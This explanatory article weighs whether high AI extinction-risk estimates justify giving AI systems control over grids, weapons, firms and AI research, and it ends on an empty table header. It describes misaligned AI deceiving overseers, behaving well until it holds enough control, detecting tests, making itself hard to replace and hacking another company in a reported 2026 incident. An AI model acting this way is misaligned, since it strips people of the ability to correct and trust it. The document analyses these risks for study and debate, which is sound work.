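# Whether the Arguments for High AI Extinction Risk Justify Giving AI Systems Control over Critical Resources and Decisions

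## What the extinction arguments claim and what handing over control means

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom set out the worry in the 2000s and 2010s, and AI companies, philosophers and scholars of international relations now argue about it. Much of the argument is about whether anyone should build very powerful AI, which is a separate question from how much authority to give such systems once they exist. An AI system could run an electricity grid, trade on financial markets, direct weapons or manage the research that produces its successors, and in each case people could keep control or hand it over. Some people who think the extinction risk is high nevertheless favour handing over control, while others only predict that it will happen.

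A high extinction risk seems to count against giving AI systems control of anything important, so an argument from high risk to handing over control needs a further premise. There are three candidates. The competition premise is that rivals will hand over control anyway, so a company or state that holds back gains little safety and loses its position. The benefit premise is that the good AI systems could do with real authority, for example in medicine or economic growth, outweighs the danger. The risk-reduction premise is that humanity already faces other threats, including pandemics, nuclear war and other people's AI, and that AI systems with power would remove more danger than they add.

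Let p be the probability of extinction if a given actor hands over control, and q the probability if that actor does not. The competition premise is that q is about as high as p, because somebody else would hand over control instead. The benefit premise is that p is higher than q but the gain B is worth the added risk, so B > (p − q) × L, where L is the loss from extinction. The risk-reduction premise is that p is lower than q. The extinction arguments concern p, and a high p does not show whether any of these premises is true. Here q is the probability when one actor holds back alone. If all actors held back together, the probability of extinction might be far lower than either p or q, so the competition premise depends heavily on whether they could agree to do so.

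### The argument from power-seeking

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how it can arise from reinforcement learning, a central training method that rewards a system for behaviour that scores well. The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training also does not show which goal a system has, because many different goals produce the same behaviour. The system may then act quite differently in situations its training did not cover. It need not be hostile or conscious to do harm. It could harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources they need.

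An AI system could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more money and computing power and nobody could switch it off. A system that plans well enough would therefore have a reason to gain influence and keep it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

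Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, confines his argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their models of the world accurately represent what they would gain by acquiring power over people. He then gives six premises, assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and asks whether all six will hold by 2070. The last column of the table gives the answers of superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting record. The firm Good Judgment collected these answers, and Carlsmith published them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

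| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
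| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The multiplication is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%. Carlsmith said that he would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster outside the six premises, and in a note of May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%. (Multiplying their medians gives only about 0.2%.)

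He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This would include extinction, but also a world in which people live on with no say in what happens. His 5% estimate therefore covers more than extinction.

Eli, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, criticizes Carlsmith for breaking the risk down into a series of steps towards catastrophe instead of asking what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Eli thinks this pushes readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith had already partly agreed, acknowledging that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total, and that a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. But he also noted that an argument with only one or two premises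 can hide how many things have to go wrong.

### Where people's decisions come in

Premises 2, 3 and 4 all depend on people deploying dangerous systems. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world, though he adds that in practice this can be a series of small decisions, each giving the system somewhat more influence. Premise 2 concerns incentives to deploy systems as well as build them. Premise 3 compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are tempting enough to deploy anyway. Premise 4 concerns systems that have already been deployed.

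Carlsmith accepts that caution will keep plainly unreliable AI off the market, just as people would stop flying if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air. He worries about systems that pass their tests and are extremely useful. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which would design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment but would take power if they got the chance. In a pandemic, somebody would use them. Those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their business and military competitors. Deployment decisions by many actors might together create a great deal of risk even if each added little, and in a race or a war some people might knowingly accept a chance of their own deaths.

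A system could break out of its training environment and gain influence that nobody meant to give it. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment, but he thinks systems that people choose to use pose the greater danger.

Carlsmith's 5% total is partly a forecast of human conduct. He expected that some people would "barrel ahead anyway", but he was not recommending it. A handover is already a step in his argument, so the 5% cannot be treated as a fixed background risk that is independent of the decision to give AI systems control. Handing over more would change the figure. The probabilities for the later steps are more useful for that decision than the total. If premises 1 to 3 are true, so that tempting but misaligned systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, Carlsmith's remaining numbers imply about a 25% chance of catastrophe (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). If deployed systems have also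 caused a trillion dollars of damage, the chance is 38%.

### Estimates since then

The figures so far date from 2021 to 2023, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, and premise 1 in particular looks different now. A reader who regards it as certain can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, which raises his original overall estimate from 5% to about 8%.

His own pessimism has grown by more than that. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys "the entire future of the human species". He attached no time span, and the outcome he meant includes the disempowerment of humanity as well as its extinction. In the same post he wrote that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans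 at nearly all cognitive tasks. He was nonetheless about to join Anthropic, one of the companies in question, because he thought he might do the most good there. That choice concerns who should work on building AI and does not commit him to putting AI systems in charge of anything.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, offer no probability of extinction. They call the likelihood of misaligned superintelligence controversial and cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That forecast gives little indication of how many people would survive such AI. The same survey also asked about catastrophe in three differently worded questions, one of them limited to the next hundred years, which produced medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. These questions covered "similarly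 permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to answer because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If others who share his doubts also declined, the medians are too high by an unknown amount.

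All of these numbers are judgements, with no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against, so the difference between 5% and 10% should not be given much importance. Where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed is more informative. The superforecasters rated premises 1 to 3 as more likely than he did, including the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. But they gave only a 5% chance that power-seeking causing trillion-dollar damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity. (They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is mostly a question of ethics.) They probably expected people to contain the damage. Containment requires people who can notice what a system is doing and stop it, and handing over control would weaken that ability. A low estimate based on the assumption that humans stay in charge therefore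 does not apply once they have handed over control.

### Control granted and control seized

An AI system can gain control because people give it control or because it takes it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) describes both routes. In this argument, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people give them most decisions wherever competence matters. The systems will also often be able to make decisions nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation. If both things happen, humans lose control of the future, and it turns out badly by human values. The same page includes the objection that people already own software far superior to them at particular tasks, which makes many "decisions" along the way, and this does not generally seem to disempower them. This objection is stronger against the first route than the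 second, since ordinary software does not scheme to gain more control.

AI systems have already taken access that nobody granted them, on a small scale. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

Giving an AI system some control can make it easier for the system to seize more. Carlsmith lists automated infrastructure, such as factories, weapons, vehicles and electrical grids, among the means by which a misaligned system might gain power. To misuse a grid run by human staff, a system has to deceive, bribe or threaten people, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm, whereas on an automated grid it only needs to send commands. Authority over money and computing power would also help, since a system can use them to pay people or run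 more copies of itself. A misaligned system with long-term aims may do best to behave well for years after deployment, until open defiance is worth the risk of correction, and every extension of its authority in the meantime improves its odds of success.

People who decide whether to extend that authority may struggle to tell honest AI systems from dishonest ones. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews, set work trials and read references, but a clever dishonest candidate will do as well on all of them as an honest one. Hadshar's version of the extinction argument, in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), includes the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in deployment. Rendall and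 colleagues report that by 2026 the most advanced systems could frequently tell when they were being tested, and sometimes changed their behaviour accordingly. Good results in trials are therefore weaker evidence of honesty for an AI system than for a new employee.

AI systems can also gain control without seizing it and without anyone deciding to hand it over. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of its three examples of AI risk, alongside election manipulation and attacks on infrastructure. The process begins with increased reliance on AI, and the paper makes no claim about how likely it is. Other writers call this process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace them.

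### Degrees of delegation

"Giving AI control" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A national electricity grid is one setting where this matters. Its engineers have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. They forecast demand, tell power stations to raise or lower their output, switch lines in and out of service, and in an emergency cut off some districts to keep the rest supplied.

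The operator might begin by letting an AI system do work such as forecasting tomorrow's demand and drafting a schedule for the power stations, which an engineer then reads and corrects. Later the operator might let another AI system review the work, so that the engineer sees only the schedules it flags. This saves the engineer some time but removes an independent check, and if both systems miss the same kind of error, the engineer won't find out.

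Letting the AI system set direction is a larger step. It then decides how much spare capacity to pay for, which lines to build, and whose supply matters most in a shortage. Engineers may still approve each schedule, but they are working towards priorities they did not choose. The last step is to let the system authorise irreversible acts. A bad schedule costs money and can be replaced the next day, but if people die because the system cut power to a district in midwinter, no later decision can undo that. Weapons are the most extreme case. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could lead states to delegate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and they name the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them.

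People can delegate the same task with different degrees of supervision. With a human in the loop, the grid's AI system proposes cutting power to a district, and an engineer must approve before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while an engineer watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone taking part in the decision. In practice, supervision can be weaker than the formal arrangement. An engineer with ten seconds to judge a recommendation based on thousands of measurements will probably approve it. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about military crises, where decision-makers who do not recognise an AI system's limits may rely on it too much.

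People can also keep control of a system that acts without them. Power grids have long used protective relays, simple devices that disconnect a faulty line faster than any person could react. Engineers chose the rule each relay follows and can change it. Whether people can take back authority matters more than whether they take part in each decision.

Authority is revocable if the operator could withdraw it tomorrow and still keep the service running. A contractual right to withdraw it does not guarantee this. Suppose an AI system has run a country's power grid well for ten years, the engineers who knew how to run it by hand have retired, and the operator has built new power stations that only the system can coordinate. The operator still has the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would black out the country, so the authority is irrevocable in practice. A misaligned system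 could bring about the same result on purpose by making itself hard to replace.

Delegation means assigning a task or decision to an AI system while people keep the practical ability to review what it does and revoke its authority. Handing over control means giving the system authority to make decisions or use resources when people no longer check its actions case by case, or could not readily take that authority back. A grid operator is delegating if an AI system drafts its schedules and an engineer corrects each one. If ten years later no engineers are left to check the schedules, the operator has handed over control, quite possibly without anyone having proposed it.

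## The case that handing over control is a forced choice

A choice is forced when a dangerous option is reasonable because every available alternative is supposedly worse. People who see the handover of control this way start from the competition premise, that rivals will give their AI systems control whatever anyone else does. This premise is not enough, because if a rival's AI systems might kill everyone, adding a second set of dangerous systems does not by itself make anyone safer. For the choice to be forced, falling behind must also lead to some harm, such as defeat in a war, bankruptcy or subjection to a reckless rival, that outweighs the danger the handover adds. Armies, firms and cautious AI developers each face a different harm of this kind.

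### War at machine speed

Suppose a warship's radar gives a minute's warning of a missile. An officer needs twenty seconds to judge whether the alarm is real and approve a shot, so the navy can require human approval. An enemy then builds faster missiles, which cut the warning to ten seconds. If the navy still requires approval, it will lose ships, so it lets the defence system fire by itself. The enemy responds by automating its own planning, to launch coordinated attacks faster than the navy's remaining human commanders can follow. Both sides had a reason to remove people from their decisions, even though neither wanted to.

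In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect warfare to force people to cede decisions to AI systems. AI systems help commanders make sense of more information than people can process. This speeds up combat, which makes it harder to fight without AI systems. Eventually nobody may be able to assess the battlefield quickly enough to make the decisions themselves. There were early signs when they wrote. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and suggested that it might later launch counterattacks without human involvement.

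The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, has made competition the basis of its AI strategy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told senior commanders and officials that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He wrote that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification policies among the possible obstacles to fielding AI quickly, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of his projects will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to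 striking it.

Hegseth's sentence comes closer than any other official statement discussed here to treating competition as a justification, but it falls well short of the full forced-choice argument. He gave no estimate of either risk and did not mention extinction. He also did not define "imperfect alignment", which most naturally means AI systems that do not behave as intended, though in a memo about a large bureaucracy it could also cover poor coordination between offices. He did not order commanders to take people out of decisions to use force, and "decision support" is compatible with a human in the loop. He argued for adopting AI quickly, whereas an argument for handing over control would also have to show that requiring human approval causes delays that lose wars.

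Handing over control may well be a forced choice in some kinds of fighting, such as defending against a missile or a cyberattack, where seconds matter. Speed matters less in a decision to start a war. It need not matter much in nuclear retaliation either, because a country with missile submarines at sea can survive a first strike and then decide what to do. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument for automating particular defences than for automating command as a whole.

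Automation also creates its own risk of disaster. In September 1983 a technical fault caused the Soviet early-warning system to report several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. In 2010 a feedback loop between trading algorithms wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, though the market soon recovered. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two cases and warn of a "flash war", in which one side's automated forces respond to a false alarm and the other side's forces respond in turn before anyone can find the fault. In their illustrative story, the military leaders know about the danger and would prefer every country to automate less, but they automate anyway because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

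Hendrycks and colleagues use hypothetical numbers to show how leaders could knowingly accept such a danger. Suppose leaders estimate that making weapons more autonomous brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons, which could lead to human extinction, but that without this step they have a 99% chance of losing a war. People at war often believe they are fighting for their existence, so rational leaders may prefer the 10% risk of losing control. The example illustrates how decisions that are rational for each country can be disastrous for all of them.

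If handing over control risks only extinction and refraining risks only defeat, the leaders' preference makes sense when defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.101). Most defeats are nowhere near that bad, since extinction would kill everyone in both countries and the rest of the world, though a people facing massacre could reasonably disagree. The illustration also leaves out the enemy's AI weapons. If the enemy has automated too, the risk of extinction is higher than 10% when the leaders hand over control and above zero when they refrain.

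### Firms with slower decision-makers

Human oversight puts a company at a greater competitive disadvantage as AI systems get faster. If a company's AI systems take ten hours to prepare a decision about its suppliers and a manager takes one hour to check it, a competitor that skips the check is only 10% faster. If AI systems become a hundred times faster, the competitor takes six minutes, while the careful company takes an hour and six minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the manager. The competitor is then eleven times as fast.

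Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If production still requires human decisions, the economy can grow only as fast as people can make them, however many machines it has. Anyone willing to remove this bottleneck could gain a lot, and they doubt that everyone would hold back for long. A firm that wants to keep some discretion may have to give it up because its competitors have. They call the result an AI takeover, even when people give up their decision-making power voluntarily. They expect it to be irreversible because AI capabilities would grow much faster than human ones.

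Firms could hand over control gradually. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines managers who check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months without an error to save time. A company whose system has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions finds it more efficient to have the system devise the next campaign. To carry out such open-ended assignments, the system may need access to bank accounts, authority over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist giving AI systems this control lose out to competitors that grant it.

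Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks natural selection applies to this process. Selection requires that AI systems differ, that new systems inherit features of old ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Developers already build new models from their most successful old ones and imitate those of their rivals. The systems that bring their users the most success will spread, and these may not be the ones people would choose on reflection. Hendrycks compares an AI agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first. The problem therefore remains even if one developer builds a scrupulous agent, as long as customers do better with another developer's.

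People have some control, however, over what selection favours. Hendrycks's less scrupulous agent gains its advantage where nobody catches it or where the fine is smaller than the profit, so better detection and larger fines would reduce that advantage. In the supplier example, a law requiring every company to have a manager check such decisions would remove the competitor's lead inside the country, though not abroad. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the law currently favours AI systems over human workers, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few comparable costs for AI systems.

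Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments would remain willing to intervene. In their account, economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour, which gives workers money to spend and gives the government a reason to care about the workers it taxes. If AI systems do the work, a state can live mainly on taxes from AI profits and has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards replacing more people. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so fewer people can do the work later.

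Gradual disempowerment of this kind could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot among AI systems. In its milder form, people stay prosperous while their influence over the economy shrinks. In the more extreme form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an earlier version of the scenario, in which autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. No person or organisation would be responsible for the machine economy as a whole, so there might be nobody to coordinate safety measures for it.

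These scenarios depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without stating it. In the supplier example, if progress paused for a long time while AI systems were only slightly faster than managers, the careful company would be at a disadvantage it could survive.

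The economic arguments are a good explanation of why a firm might hand over control, but they provide little justification for doing so. When a company loses to a competitor, its owners lose money and its staff lose their jobs, but its customers buy from somebody else. One bankruptcy hardly matters compared with even a small increase in the risk of extinction. Competition becomes a serious justification only if falling behind has much wider effects, such as making a whole country too poor to defend itself, and then the argument is again about national security.

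### Cautious developers and careless rivals

Some people who take the extinction risk very seriously want careful developers to stay ahead of careless ones. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discusses the deployment problem, the question of what a developer should do when it could soon have extremely powerful AI that may be dangerous. He imagines a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build such AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. If Magma hurries, its own systems may be misaligned, but if it waits too long, somebody less careful may deploy misaligned systems first, a danger Karnofsky calls "inaction risk".

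Karnofsky would have Magma try safer measures before it gambles. It should begin with alignment research, tighter security and agreements with other companies, while an international agency monitors dangerous projects. Once Magma is confident that some of its systems are powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it can use them to reduce inaction risk, for instance in research that keeps cautious developers ahead. If this is not enough, governments may have to suppress dangerous projects, even by cyberattack or the threat of military force. If that also fails, he considers deploying systems with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, on the grounds that other people's would be worse. He wants this to be "a true last resort" and sets a high bar for it, because any developer will be inclined to believe that the world is better off if it goes first.

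Even the last resort does not have to involve handing over control. Magma could use AI systems to look for weaknesses in computer networks while its engineers approve every repair. The case for a handover arises if Magma, like the navy with ten seconds' warning, has to respond to a rival's AI systems faster than its engineers can follow, or in ways they cannot understand.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky explained why he expects restraint by careful companies to achieve little. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, thinks too many of its competitors do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore disagrees with the many people who think the AI companies would all like to slow down but cannot trust each other. If everyone who shared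 his worries left AI development, he expects progress would slow only slightly. This is his judgement of other people's motives, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic, since his wife is its president and co-founder. His argument is also about who should build AI. He was more cautious about giving AI systems authority, warning as Carlsmith does that a misaligned system might behave well until people had given it enough control.

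Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a national lead in superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he describes the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and the Iraqi army lost between 20,000 and 50,000. A lead of a year or more in superintelligence might be just as decisive. It might even let a country locate its enemy's submarines and destroy its nuclear forces before they could be used, removing the time for reflection that submarines now provide.

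Aschenbrenner also thinks losing to China would be much worse than an ordinary military defeat, because it could end political freedom for the foreseeable future. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings because they depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them. In his view, a dictator with robotic forces programmed for perfect obedience would not have this fear and could remain in power permanently.

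Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly for the sake of safety. He argues that a two-year lead would let it delay for six months at a critical point, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research, while a two-month lead would leave too little time to stop and deal with a problem in its AI systems. He considers an early treaty unrealistic because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. The nuclear reductions of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this story of national rivalry makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Chinese officials who read that America intends to win have more reason to race themselves.

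Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that people have time to make decisions, and nothing in this argument requires them to let AI systems decide instead. Staying ahead without handing over control is hardest in AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed, and suggest that it could produce decades of progress in a few months. Human researchers could not read all of that work, let alone check it. A developer that insisted on checking would fall behind one that did not, but giving up the checks would mean handing over decisions about how to build the next generation of AI. A developer with a long lead has time for the checks, so the argument for staying ahead becomes an argument for handing over control only when the lead is too short to be useful for safety.

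### Predicting a handover and defending one

Most of the people who describe these pressures want to resist them, as their recommendations make clear.

| Source | What they expect | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Competition removes oversight and favours AI agents that disregard human interests | Careful design of AI motives, constraints on AI actions, institutions that encourage cooperation |
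| Hendrycks and colleagues | Armies and firms cede decisions to AI systems | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People who resist replacing humans lose their positions to people who do not | Research and policies to protect human influence, though they know of no adequate plan |
| Growiec and Prettner | Competition leads to an irreversible AI takeover | Much more spending on AI safety, and possibly not building such AI at all |
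| Karnofsky | Careless developers may deploy dangerous systems if careful ones wait | Safe systems to contain the danger, risky ones only as a last resort |
| Aschenbrenner | China competes hard and early treaties fail | An American-led lead, partly spent on safety |
| Department of War | Military AI remains a race | Rapid adoption, accepting the risks of imperfect alignment |

None of these people claims both that AI will probably cause extinction and that governments or companies should therefore hand over control now, so a reader has to assemble the full forced-choice argument from their separate claims. Hendrycks, Kulveit and the economists predict that rivals will hand over control, Aschenbrenner gives a reason to fear losing, and Hegseth and Karnofsky show how somebody might accept a dangerous system to avoid a worse outcome. A reader can accept all of the predictions and still reject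 the conclusion that governments or companies should hand over control.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that executives who insist on human oversight will eventually lose their jobs to others who do not. This prediction does not settle what an individual executive should do. She might conclude that refusing is pointless, since the company will hand over control either way, or that she should ask for a law that binds every company. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the second conclusion. They regard failure to coordinate and stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, so they want governments to change the conditions under which companies and armies compete.

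The prediction can also be partly self-fulfilling. If two governments each plan to automate their forces because they expect the other to, each one's plans are good evidence that the other's expectation is correct. Both could be right, even though neither would have automated if it had expected the other to hold back.

### A worked comparison

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. It compares handing over control with refraining when there is one rival. The letters q and L have new meanings here:

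- r is the probability that our own handover causes extinction.
- R is the probability that the rival's handover causes extinction, if it happens.
- q is the probability that the rival hands over control if we refrain.
- k is the probability that the rival hands over control if we do so too.
- L is the harm of losing to the rival, as a share of the harm of extinction.

Extinction counts as a harm of 1. If we refrain from handing control to AI systems, the rival hands over control with probability q, and this causes extinction with probability R. If the rival's handover does not cause extinction, we survive but lose to the rival, which counts as a harm of L. If the rival also refrains, there is no harm.

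Expected cost of refraining = qR + q(1 − R)L

If we hand over control, we face the risk r from our own systems and, if we survive that, the risk kR from the rival's. To favour the case for handover, the example assumes that it removes all danger of losing.

Expected cost of handing over = r + (1 − r)kR

Suppose our handover has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the more careless rival's has a 30% chance. The rival is 90% likely to go ahead whatever we do, and losing is a fifth as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm from refraining is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.396. The expected harm from handing over is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.343, so handing over is the better choice. The table shows what happens when some of the assumptions change.

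| Assumptions | Cost of refraining | Cost of handing over | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1, R = 0.3, q = k = 0.9, L = 0.2 | 0.396 | 0.343 | Handing over |
| The same, but L = 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.343 | Refraining |
| The same as the first row, but k = 0.2 | 0.396 | 0.154 | Handing over |
| The same as the first row, but q = 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.343 | Refraining |
| The same as the first row, but r = 0.2 and R = 0.6 | 0.612 | 0.632 | Refraining |

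In the first row, handing over control has the lower expected harm, even though it raises the probability of extinction from 27% (0.9 × 0.3) to 34.3%. If the rival's behaviour does not depend on ours, a handover can only add to the risk of extinction, so the only argument for it is the harm of losing. With these numbers, the two options have equal expected harm when losing is about 12% as bad as extinction.

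People will disagree about L for good reasons. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship may put it far above 0.2, while for two firms competing over customers it is practically zero. A government may also weigh its own defeat more heavily than people in other countries would. So a lower expected loss for one side does not show that that side may impose the risk on everybody, or that "someone else would do it" is an excuse.

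The last row of the table doubles both extinction risks, which reverses the result in favour of refraining. A higher risk makes our own handover more dangerous. It also makes the rival less likely to survive its handover and rule over us, so we gain less by competing. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator whose AI systems reliably obey him, but somebody who thinks misalignment is very likely should give that outcome a lower probability.

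A handover can also reduce the risk of extinction, but only if it makes the rival less likely to hand over control. In the third row, it cuts the rival's probability of a handover from 90% to 20%, and the risk of extinction falls from 27% to 15.4%. Advocates of a cautious leader hope for this outcome. With the same extinction risks, our handover lowers the total risk if it brings the rival's probability below about 63%. That might happen if our systems could stop the rival's project or persuade the rival to accept a deal. But if the rival sees our handover as a threat and speeds up its own, k stays high.

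Our restraint can also make the rival less likely to go ahead. In the fourth row, the rival is only 30% likely to go ahead if we refrain, so refraining is much better. A smaller effect can also change the result. With L at 0.2, refraining is better if it reduces the rival's probability of going ahead from 90% to below about 78%. Karnofsky's view of the AI companies suggests that restraint by one of them would have less effect than this, but governments that fear a flash war may respond differently.

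The assumption that a handover prevents defeat also favors handing over. If both sides hand over control and we still have an even chance of defeat, the expected harm from handing over in the first row rises from 0.343 to about 0.400, slightly more than the expected harm from refraining. The argument is therefore weak in an evenly matched race, even though the pressure to hand over control is greatest there. The formula also treats the two extinction risks as independent. A flash war would require automated forces on both sides, so our handover could add more danger than r if the rival had already automated its forces.

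In this example, neither side would lose anything if both refrained. But if each government assumes the other is 90% likely to hand over control, both can calculate that they should expect to lose less by doing the same, and end up with an extinction risk of well over a quarter.

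## The case that the benefits are worth the risk

A government with no rivals might still accept some risk of extinction if it expected enough benefit from AI. Supporters of this benefit premise mainly expect faster economic growth and longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones weighs both against extinction. He calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up" and does not claim to know whether people should shut AI down. He uses simple models to find out which assumptions the answer depends on.

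### Growth against a yearly risk

Jones imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, to use it. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep their higher consumption forever.

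The best choice of T depends on how much people value extra consumption compared with staying alive. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death has zero utility, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The parameter γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can never exceed ū, even if consumption is infinite.

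Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no greater than g, where δ is the risk of extinction from that year of AI, g is the economic growth it brings, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If δ is 1% and g is 10%, another year of AI is worthwhile because the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them. They should stop running the AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

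| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
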